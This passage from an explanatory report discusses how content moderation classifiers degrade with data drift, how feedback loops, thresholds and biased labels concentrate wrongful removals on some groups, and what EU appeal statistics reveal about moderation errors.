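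P_t(x, Y) = P_t(Y | x) · P_t(x)

P_t(x) describes what people post, and P_t(Y | x) is the probability that a post with features x has the property.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone, usually because of new topics and words. In early 2020, people began to write about lockdowns and a new virus. The claim that garlic cures the virus was false from the start, but a classifier trained on posts from 2019 had no similar examples.

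Prior shift is a change in the share of posts that are violating, without a change in what violating or harmless posts look like. During election week, for example, false claims about polling places might rise from 1% to 5% of posts about voting, then fall back. The classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same, but its precision rises and falls with that share.

Concept drift occurs when words take on a new meaning, so that P(Y | x) changes. "Gammon", a British word for ham, became a political insult. The old meaning often survives. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) searched more than 20,000 candidate terms for words that had gained a derogatory sense and kept a harmless one. Their final list has 19 terms, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". A classifier that always treats "snowflake" as an insult will flag posts about the weather.

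A platform can also change its rule or its view of the facts. In February 2021, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to its list of false claims to remove. On 26 May it announced that it would stop removing the claim, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin and consultation with public health experts. Facebook no longer treated the question as settled, though it did not declare the claim true.

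This is also a change in P(Y | x), but it resulted from a decision on a known date. The wording of the posts and the origin of the virus had not changed. A classifier trained on removals from those three and a half months would still flag posts that Facebook now allowed.

### Accuracy over months and years

Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, followed 48 news sites through 40 weeks of 2018. They labelled about 158,500 articles as mainstream, unreliable or heavily biased, based on who published them. They trained classifiers on the first two weeks, using features such as punctuation, sentence length and emotional language, and tested them on each later week.

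Over 38 weeks, the AUC for separating unreliable from mainstream articles fell from 0.94 to 0.87, and for biased articles it fell from 0.87 to 0.83. Horne and colleagues called this slower than expected, yet Verhoeven and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that performance degrades quickly. Both descriptions are defensible, because an AUC of 0.87 is still high, but the chance that a random unreliable article scores below a random mainstream one more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. The AUC of classifiers that used only writing style fell much further, from 0.94 to 0.74.

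Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, found that the performance of fake news classifiers varied with outside events and article topics. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues in which F1 scores for hate speech detection dropped by more than 10–15% on posts far in time from the training data.

The misinfo-general results for neighbouring years suggest that the loss can be small if the publishers stay the same. Verhoeven and colleagues' classifier, trained on articles from 2020, had an MCC of 0.47 on that year and 0.45 on 2022. The 2018 study also used the same 48 sites throughout, which may be one reason the decline it found was slow. Both studies used publisher labels, so they show only that publishers' writing habits change slowly.

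Some apparent effects of time may come from prior shift, a change in how common each category is. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) used Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts with images, sorted into six categories such as satire and manipulated content. Guan divided posts from 2013 to 2018 into 35 periods of 60 days, trained classifiers on each period and tested them on all the others. Classifiers did worse when the category shares differed more between the training and test periods, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between that difference and performance. On Yelp reviews, where the shares were more stable, the correlation was −0.41.

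Guan concludes that training on data close in time to the test data helps largely because the category shares are then similar, but the figures support this less clearly than the correlation suggests. With the difference in shares held fixed, each additional period between training and testing still lowered the F1 score by about 0.4 points. Ten periods would therefore lower it by about 4 points, compared with about 3 points for the average difference in shares between stretches. The dataset also caused some of the shift, because one category, imposter content, does not appear in the first 13 periods.

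### Twenty language models on six years of posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech that changes over time, without training them further for the task. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and included Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool.

The first experiment used English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, with a separate F1 score for hateful and for non-hateful posts in each year. Between the first and the last year, the score for hateful posts fell for 15 of the 20 models, while the score for non-hateful posts rose for 19. These are four of the models:

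| Model | Hateful, 2017 | Hateful, 2022 | Non-hateful, 2017 | Non-hateful, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 60.3% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 68.5% | 52.5% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Perspective | 49.4% | 44.3% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0% | 0% | 67.1% | 82.8% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on older associations between words and miss newer ones. But a change in the share of hateful posts could produce much of the same pattern. FLAN-T5-small did not correctly identify a single hateful post in any year. If it called every post non-hateful, its recall for that class was 1 and its precision was the share of non-hateful posts, q. Its F1 score was then

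F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

Solving for q gives about 50% in 2017 and 71% in 2022, so the share of hateful posts in the test data fell from about 50% to about 29%.

That fall alone lowers the F1 score for hateful posts. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% would score 76% in 2017 and 63% in 2022, even if it treated every kind of post as before. GPT-4o fell from 76% to 60%. Its scores imply it found about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. For Perspective, the same calculation gives a recall of about 35% in 2017 and 34% in 2022, and almost no change in false positives.

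Some models seem to have missed a larger share of hateful posts in the later year. For FLAN-T5-large, recall drops from about 78% to 70%. But the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts, which is too small to establish a difference of that size. The falling share of hateful posts may also reflect how the dataset was compiled rather than what happened on Reddit.

The second experiment gives clearer evidence about language because it changes only one word or phrase at a time. It used 341 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair had the same meaning, so a model should have given them the same label, but one contained a new expression from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid". Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs, with a maximum of 16%. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. Larger models did not consistently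 change their labels less often. Some models never changed their label, but most of these gave every sentence the same label.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings in these experiments with their rankings on four established hate speech tests, including HateCheck. Seven of the eight correlations were negative or close to zero, but all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so 20 models were too few to show whether the rankings are related. The team takes the correlations as a sign that fixed tests do not predict performance on changing language, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

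### What retraining fixes

Horne and colleagues retrained their classifiers every week, either on the last two, four or eight weeks of articles or on everything collected so far. All these versions outperformed the classifier left unchanged. But how much retraining helps depends on what has changed.

New topics and words need correctly labelled new examples. For prior shift, engineers may only need to adjust the scores. If they know the old share of violating posts, π, and the new share, π′, they can convert each score into odds and multiply:

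new odds = old odds · [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

When the share of violating posts rises from 1% to 5%, the odds that a given post is violating are multiplied by about 5.2. A post with an old score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 5.2, so its new score is 0.84. This correction works only if the old scores were accurate probabilities and violating and non-violating posts each look the same as they did before.

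After concept drift, old and new examples contradict each other. Engineers can drop the old ones or give them less weight, but if they drop too many, the classifier may lose a word's older, harmless meaning. Retraining after a rule change can do harm unless engineers first relabel the affected posts. If Facebook had trained a new classifier in June 2021 on its archive of removals, the classifier would have learned the rule that the company had just abandoned.

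Another difficulty is that correct labels for new events arrive late. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that the necessary context is often unavailable while news is emerging. Annotators can't reliably label the Millbrook warning until the laboratory finishes its tests. A fact-checker must then choose the claim, publish a verdict and pass it on. By the time engineers have retrained the classifier, most people who were going to see the post may already have seen it.

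The weekly retraining in the 2018 study avoided this delay by using publisher labels. Horne and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for finding articles from extremely unreliable sites. But retraining on these labels updates the classifier only on how such sites write, not on the facts of a new event.

### When the classifier changes its own data

Using a classifier can also cause drift, which is called a performative shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such shifts. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

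Let θ be the settings of the model and D(θ) the pattern of data that results when people know or feel its effects. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ loss of θ on data from D(θ) ]

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data its own use produces, so that retraining on those data gives back the same model. Stable and optimal models can differ because stability compares models only on the data the stable model produces, whereas performative risk measures each model's loss on the data that model would produce.

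For a small example, suppose a platform looks at posts that contain a certain code word for illegal pills. The model consists of one number, θ, its estimate of the share of these posts that really offer pills. When the platform ignores the word, the share is 60%. As the score rises, sellers switch to other words, and the share becomes

share = 0.6 − ε · θ

Here ε is the sensitivity. After each round, the engineers set θ to the share they find in the latest posts. The first model has θ = 0.6 because they trained it before the sellers reacted.

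| Model | θ if ε = 0.5 | θ if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Second | 0.300 | 0 |
| Third | 0.450 | 0.600 |
| Fourth | 0.375 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0.413 | 0.600 |

With ε = 0.5, the model's score approaches 0.4, which is stable because a score of 0.4 leads to a share of exactly 40%. With ε = 1, the score never settles, because sellers return to the word whenever the score drops to zero and leave when it rises.

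Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

In general, the sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the model. The distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance that the points in one must move to turn it into the other. In the example with ε = 0.5, raising the score by 0.1 changes the answer for 5% of the posts.

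Strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If γ is large, the data clearly favour one model, and a small change in the data moves the best model only a little. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. The squared error in the example, (Y − θ)², has a slope of 2(θ − Y), which changes by 2 for each unit of change in θ or Y, so γ and β are both 2. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which here equals the sensitivity, ε. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the distance therefore at least halves each round and retraining converges, as the table shows. Retraining does not converge at a sensitivity of 1.

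The stable point in the example, θ = 0.4, is not quite optimal. Its average squared error is 0.2400, compared with 0.2388 at θ = 0.425, where the higher score drives away a few more sellers and makes the remaining posts slightly easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data respond too strongly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

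Even the performative optimum may not serve the platform's purpose. The loss in the example covers only posts with the code word, so it does not rise if every seller moves to another word and sells as many pills as before. The strategic classification game is a special case of this theory, and the platform's best rule in it is the performative optimum.

The conditions for convergence are hard to check on a real platform. The theory assumes that using the same model twice would produce the same data, but news and slang also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) therefore tries to detect which drift the predictions cause. The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its weights, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of the network's predictions. *When Predictions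 Shape Reality* (2026) reviews later variants, including one that limits how much the model can change in each round of retraining. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on credit records with simulated responses, so their experiment doesn't show how sensitive social network users are to changes in a model.

### Labels that depend on past removals

A classifier can also change the labels in its next training set even when users' posts stay the same. If a platform uses past enforcement decisions as labels, a removed post counts as a violation unless an appeal by its author or a chance check by a reviewer leads to a correction. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the platform gets corrected labels for only some posts, and its own decisions affect which ones.

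A platform can still read a post it has removed, whereas a bank can never observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. But removal does eliminate some evidence, because other users can't report or contradict a post they can't see, and fact-checkers, who tend to pick popular claims, have less reason to examine it. If engineers also leave removed posts out of the training data, the classifier loses its newest examples of violations. Horne and colleagues simulated a similar loss, in which malicious publishers blocked the collection of their articles, and every classifier performed much worse.

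Suppose that 1,000 posts in a month warn about contaminated water, and 300 of the warnings are false. The classifier can distinguish only an alarmed tone from a calm one. It removes the 500 alarmed posts, because they score above its threshold of 0.80, and leaves the 500 calm ones up. Of the 300 authors whose true warnings it removed, 30 appeal and win. Users report 20 of the 100 false posts that stayed up, and reviewers remove them. The platform then trains the next classifier on the resulting labels:

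| Posts | False | True | Actual share of false posts | Labelled as violations | Share in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed, removed | 200 | 300 | 40% | 470 | 94% |
| Calm, left up | 100 | 400 | 20% | 20 | 4% |

The new classifier gives alarmed posts a score of about 0.94 and calm ones about 0.04. It removes the same kinds of post as before and the same share of authors appeal, so the next round of labels looks the same. Perdomo and colleagues call such a classifier performatively stable. Its precision measured against the labels is 94%, although 60% of the posts it removes are true warnings. Its errors on calm posts also persist, because the labels record only a fifth of the false calm posts.

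More appeals would help, but in this example more than 100 authors would have to win before the score of alarmed posts fell below 0.80. That is a third of the authors whose posts the platform wrongly removed.

A random audit sample breaks the cycle because its labels don't depend on the classifier's decisions. Suppose reviewers fact-check 100 of the 1,000 posts, chosen at random from both those removed and those left up. On average, the sample will contain 50 alarmed posts, 20 of them false, and 50 calm posts, 10 of them false. The platform can now estimate the precision of its removals at about 40%. With only 50 posts the estimate is rough, but even the upper end of its 95% range, about 54%, is far below the 94% calculated from the enforcement labels.

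The effect of the audit depends on how the engineers use the sample. If they correct the labels of the audited posts and train on all 1,000 posts, about 443 of the 500 alarmed posts are still labelled as violations. The score of alarmed posts falls only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the removals continue. If they train on the audited posts alone, or give them enough weight to represent all the others, the score of alarmed posts falls to 0.40 and that of calm posts rises to 0.20.

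Neither score reaches the threshold, so the platform would then remove nothing. It would leave up the 300 true warnings a month that the old classifier had removed, but also the 200 false ones. The audit corrects the scores but doesn't give the classifier any new way to tell true warnings from false ones.

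## Over-removal, rare content and who is affected

In the water-warning example, the platform each month took down 300 true warnings that its own rules allowed. Such mistakes are called over-removal, whether a classifier or a person makes them.

A rule can also be too broad. If a platform bans all discussion of suicide, it is following its rule when it removes a support group's posts. A more accurate classifier would remove more of these posts, so only changing the rule would help the group.

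A company may also remove a post that it knows its rules allow, because it fears a fine or a lawsuit. A better classifier wouldn't prevent this. The Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* (2025) raises this concern about the DSA, which requires very large platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against certain risks but doesn't define those words. The Board believes this may encourage overly broad restrictions. It also found that platforms' risk assessments and audits focus more on whether measures work than on whether they are proportionate. This finding supports the argument that companies have an incentive to remove too much, but it doesn't show how many posts they remove for fear of a fine or a lawsuit.

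### Four test cases

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram about the signs of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post, although the company's rules allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the system had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in the image. Facebook agreed that the removal was a mistake and restored the post in December, after Breast Cancer Awareness Month had ended. This was over-removal because the classifier detected nudity in general, while the rule banned only nudity without an exempt purpose.

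Meta improved its detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, this contributed to sending human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta's systems would previously have removed, according to the company's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. The figure doesn't show how many wrongful removals remained. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) describes 15 more breast cancer posts from late 2024, which Meta restored only after the Board asked about them.

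It is harder to decide whether removing documentation of war crimes counts as over-removal. If a rule bans graphic violence but exempts footage that documents abuses, removing the footage is over-removal. If the rule has no exemption, the removal is correct under the rule, but the rule may be too broad. Meta also has a newsworthiness allowance, which it uses to leave up some posts that would otherwise break its rules. A classifier that removes such a video has followed the written rule, but a person considering the allowance might have kept it. Whether this is over-removal depends on how clearly the allowance's criteria cover the video.

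An exception may also protect a user who quotes a slur to condemn it, though the user may not be able to read that exception. Meta's rule on violence and incitement once had an exception for raising awareness that appeared only in internal guidance for reviewers. Meta later published the exception on the Board's recommendation. Removing a post that such an exception covers is over-removal, even if the public rule seems to ban the post.

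Removing a true article under a rule against false claims is over-removal, even if the article's publisher is rated unreliable. If the rule instead limits the reach of poorly rated publishers, a platform that limits the article's reach has applied the rule correctly, and any objection is to the rule itself. A platform that announces a rule against false claims but trains its classifier on publisher ratings is in effect enforcing a rule against poorly rated publishers.

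### Why most flagged posts can be innocent

A classifier with a low false positive rate can still flag mostly innocent posts if violations are rare. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts break a rule, and that the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%:

- Of the 1,000 posts that break the rule, it flags 900.
- Of the 99,000 posts that don't, it flags 1,980.
- Its precision is 900 / (900 + 1,980), or about 31%.

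With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f, the general formula is:

precision = π · r / (π · r + (1 − π) · f)

The same classifier has a very different precision at other levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Precision | Innocent posts flagged per violating post flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 22 |

Researchers often test classifiers on datasets in which half the posts are violations, which makes precision look far higher than it would be on a platform. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services on such datasets. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Amazon's service had a recall of 91.9% and a false positive rate of 7.5%. Those rates give a precision of 92% on the balanced data, but would give only 11% if 1% of posts were violations. Perspective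 had a lower recall, 79.1%, but its false positive rate of 3.3% would give it a precision of 19%, also with 1% violations. The rates on a platform could well be different, partly because the study used only comments on which all the annotators had agreed.

A platform can raise precision by raising the threshold. These invented numbers continue the example of 100,000 posts, with the original threshold at 0.1:

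| Threshold | Violating posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Violating posts left up | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 1,980 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 100 | 400 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 20 | 600 | 95% |

### The threshold with the lowest cost

To choose between these thresholds, someone has to decide how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, C_R the cost of removing an innocent post and C_M the cost of leaving up a violating one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the post then has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_R, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p · C_M. Removal is the cheaper choice if

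(1 − p) · C_R < p · C_M

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_R / (C_R + C_M)

If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the best threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a wrongful removal is nine times as bad, it is 0.9. The total costs in the example confirm this:

| Cost of a wrongful removal and of a missed violation | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.9 |
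|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 2,880 | 3,700 | 5,420 |
| 1 and 1 | 2,080 | 500 | 620 |
| 9 and 1 | 17,920 | 1,300 | 780 |

The formula has no separate term for prevalence because p already reflects it. It works only if the scores are accurate probabilities for the platform's actual posts, so if the classifier was trained on data with a different prevalence, engineers first have to correct its scores. The formula also doesn't account for gaming, which can be a reason for a stricter threshold.

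A wrongful label does less damage than a wrongful removal, so it can make sense to label posts at a classifier score of 0.60 but remove them only at 0.95.

### Why people can agree on the numbers but not the threshold

Two people can accept every count in the table of thresholds and still choose different rows, because they may disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Someone who cares most about open debate may consider a wrongful removal worse than a missed insult, while someone who is insulted every day may think the opposite. The two errors also harm different people, the author when a post is wrongly removed and the target when abuse is missed. A company may also consider its own costs, such as fines for leaving up illegal posts.

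People also disagree about how much harm a single post does. The Oversight Board has often split over "cumulative harm", the idea that thousands of similar posts can do damage even if no single post does. In one case, a majority decided that Meta had to remove blackface caricatures to protect Black people's rights to equality and non-discrimination. Anyone who accepts cumulative harm will give C_M a higher value and choose a lower threshold. However, Board member Paolo Carozza favours presuming that an ambiguous word is being used reasonably, though he acknowledges the trade-offs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*.

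In January 2025, Meta loosened its enforcement, which its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* notes that the company published no error rates to support this. Meta stopped proactively scanning for less severe violations, which is a judgement about how to weigh missed violations against wrongful removals. It also changed its rules, for instance to allow posts that call gay people mentally ill. Such posts no longer count as missed violations, so Meta's measured error rate could improve without any change in what gay users see.

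Adding up harms also hides who bears them. The total for 1,980 wrongful removals is the same whether they are spread across all users or fall mostly on one group.

### How labels concentrate errors

Classifiers trained on proxy labels tend to make more errors about some groups than others. One reason is that researchers often collect training posts by searching for slurs and other abusive terms, so words for a group appear mostly in attacks on it. In HateXplain, one of the datasets Hartmann and colleagues used, 85% of the sentences they found with neutral words for minority groups were labeled "hate speech". A classifier can learn to treat such a word as a sign of hate speech and then give high scores to harmless posts by people who use it to describe themselves.

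Dixon and colleagues found this problem in Perspective in 2018. Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber recount in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). Its training data came from discussions between Wikipedia editors, where many comments that used "gay" as an insult were labelled "toxic". Other identity terms were also unusually common in the toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues tested for this with sentence templates, changing only the identity term.

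Annotators can also misread a dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two Twitter datasets with about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

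The team then trained a classifier on each dataset. The first wrongly called 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, meaning English with a vocabulary typical of white users. The second wrongly called 26.0% of non-abusive tweets in African American English abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. But among tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, it called 30.5% of the white-aligned ones normal, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

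These error rates are calculated on the assumption that the annotators' labels are correct. If annotators wrongly labelled harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, the true false positive rate was higher. To test for this kind of bias, Sap and colleagues asked people to rate 1,351 tweets, telling some of them which dialect a tweet was in and asking others to consider the author's likely race. People given neither prompt judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings, compared with 33.1% for those told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race. Some of the drop may be due to people not wanting to seem prejudiced, but it shows that the same text can get a different label depending on what the annotator knows about its author.

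Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets, then applied them to samples from 1.1 million tweets by people whose vocabulary was typical of Black users and 14.5 million by people whose vocabulary was typical of white users. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave tweets from the Black-aligned group a negative label, such as "hate speech" or "sexism", significantly more often. One classifier labeled 4.9% of the Black-aligned group's tweets as hate speech and 17.3% as offensive, compared with 1.9% and 6.5% for the white-aligned group.

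These tweets were unlabeled, so the differences are in how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets, not in false positive rates. Part of the gap could reflect differences in how often the groups use certain words, so Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that contained the same word, such as a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The gap was smaller in most cases but did not disappear.

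### Whether newer moderation models show the same pattern

In tests from 2024, Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services still relied on identity terms. In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half were toxic. The team also replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities, leaving the sentences otherwise unchanged. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service seemed the least affected.

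The evidence for large language models is more mixed. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models from Chinese developers on the HateCheck cases. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful cases) above 95%. One, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups.

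When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group named, GLM's false positive rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people than the average for the other six groups. This is weak evidence of a remaining bias, because the comparison used only 96 harmless templates and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Most of the other differences in false positives also largely disappeared. These models seem to react much less to the mere mention of a group than the older classifiers did, but they still flag posts by people who use reclaimed slurs.

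Some models also still make errors on quotations. One of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. In its explanations, it labelled the words as a quotation but still counted them against the post. The error was about equally common for all the groups, but people who often receive abuse probably have more reason to quote it.

Language models can associate topics, as well as groups, with toxicity. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that political themes were most strongly associated with wrongful toxicity judgements, and that more advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo had sharper stereotypes. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) also concludes that models often overreact to sensitive terms.

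The recent evidence on dialect is less direct. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. On average, the models' accuracy in matching human preferences was about 4% lower for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream white English. This suggests that the bias persists in some newer systems, but reward models don't decide which posts to remove. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of the commercial services' false positives by hand and attributed 1% to 7% of them to dialect, depending on the service.

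### The risk of a laxer threshold

Raising the threshold would restore many of the posts by these groups that platforms wrongly remove, but it would also leave up more abuse against the same groups. In the example of 100,000 posts, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 restores 1,960 innocent posts and leaves up 500 more violating ones. If most of those 500 attack the group whose members wrote many of the restored posts, more of the group's posts stay up, but it is less protected from abuse. The Oversight Board points out that abuse can drive people off a platform, so leaving it up can restrict speech too.

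Hartmann and colleagues found that the services wrongly flagged harmless posts about LGBTQIA+ people but also missed much of the hate against them, especially if it contained no slurs. On ToxiGen, a dataset made up largely of machine-written statements of this subtler kind, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of toxic ones. Google's service wrongly flagged 39.1% and missed 35.5%. A platform that switched from Google's settings to Perspective's would greatly reduce over-removal but leave up about twice as much of this abuse.

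A platform can sometimes reduce both wrongful flags and misses by using a classifier that better separates hateful posts from harmless ones. Changing the threshold can't reduce both. On ToxiGen, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless statements and missed 51.9% of toxic ones, while Microsoft's wrongly flagged 16.4% and missed 63.9%.

Wang and Song found that some language models miss hate against women more often than hate against other groups. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. Hy4's explanation labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the model classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. It made a similar distinction in 22 of the 30 templates in which it missed hate against women.

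Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic only lowered Hy4's gap for women from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The definition didn't mention immigration status, and the gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Changing the threshold probably wouldn't close the gap for women either, because on average the models were about as confident in their errors about women as in their errors about other groups.

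## What appeals and platform reports show about wrong decisions

Under the Digital Services Act, users in the European Union can contest a moderation decision with the platform and then with an independent settlement body. In the law's first two years, platforms reversed almost 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal complaints, or about 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The figures include restrictions on accounts and on the reach of posts as well as removals.

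The Commission did not state how many decisions nobody contested, but there must have been many. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million decision records that eight social networks filed in the second half of 2025 alone.

### Independent review of removals and of posts left up

Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body in Dublin, judges whether a platform followed its own rules. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). It issued 10,285 decisions in that time:

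| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases it reviewed. Including defaults would raise the figure to 88%, but a default means only that the platform failed to send the content. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the Centre could review fewer than 150. It overturned about 35% of those it reviewed.

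Users can also complain that a platform left up a post that breaks its rules. The next table covers only reviewed cases, and "overturned" means that the Centre disagreed with the platform:

| Rule | Removals reviewed | Overturned | Posts left up, reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 591 | 52% | 2,160 | 63% |
| Hate speech | 77 | 45% | 1,433 | 70% |
| Violence and crime | 20 | 60% | 183 | 75% |
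| Fraud and scams | 33 | 58% | 45 | 80% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% | 18 | 61% |
| Restricted goods | 100 | 65% | 19 | 0% |
| Misinformation | 12 | 0% | 310 | 31% |

The Centre found that platforms had wrongly left up 1,006 of the 1,433 posts in the hate speech cases. The share was highest for TikTok, at 83%, followed by Instagram at 74%, Facebook at 61% and YouTube at 58%. For restricted goods, all the errors were wrongful removals, but only 19 complaints were about posts left up, which is too few to show much.

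Misinformation had the lowest rate of any large category. The Centre agreed that the post could stay up in more than two-thirds of the complaints about false or misleading posts. It judges posts by the platform's rules, which allow many false claims, so its agreement doesn't mean that those posts were true.

Three civil society groups submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up, roughly half of the total. Such groups search for violations and choose which ones to submit. The Centre sided with the Slovak group digiQ in 84% of its cases and with the Polish group NEVER AGAIN in 64%. The difference could reflect how well platforms moderate in Slovak and Polish, or how strictly each group selected its cases.

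Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* (2026) reports that the Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, attributes many of the failures to weak review of context, limited language expertise and gaming, such as replacing a slur with symbols or mixing alphabets. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, and it knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms carried out its decisions on the three groups' disputes.

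### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose that a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and that users appeal 10,000 of the removals. Reviewers, who in this example never make mistakes, reverse 3,000 of them. The reversal rate is 30%, but the error rate could be 1% or 20%:

| | If 1% of removals are wrong | If 20% of removals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 200,000 |
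| Appeals against them | 3,000 (30%) | 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Correct removals | 990,000 | 800,000 |
| Appeals against them | 7,000 (0.7%) | 7,000 (0.9%) |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |

In the first case, users are about 42 times as likely to appeal a wrongful removal as a correct one. In the second, they are less than twice as likely. In general, if reviewers judge every appeal correctly,

odds of reversal = odds that a removal is wrong · (appeal rate for wrongful removals / appeal rate for correct removals)

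The reversal rate equals the error rate only if people appeal wrongful and correct removals equally often. If they appeal wrongful removals at least as often as correct ones, the reversal rate is an upper limit on the error rate. The number of reversals divided by all removals is a lower limit. Here the limits are 30% and 0.3%, so appeals alone don't give a precise error rate.

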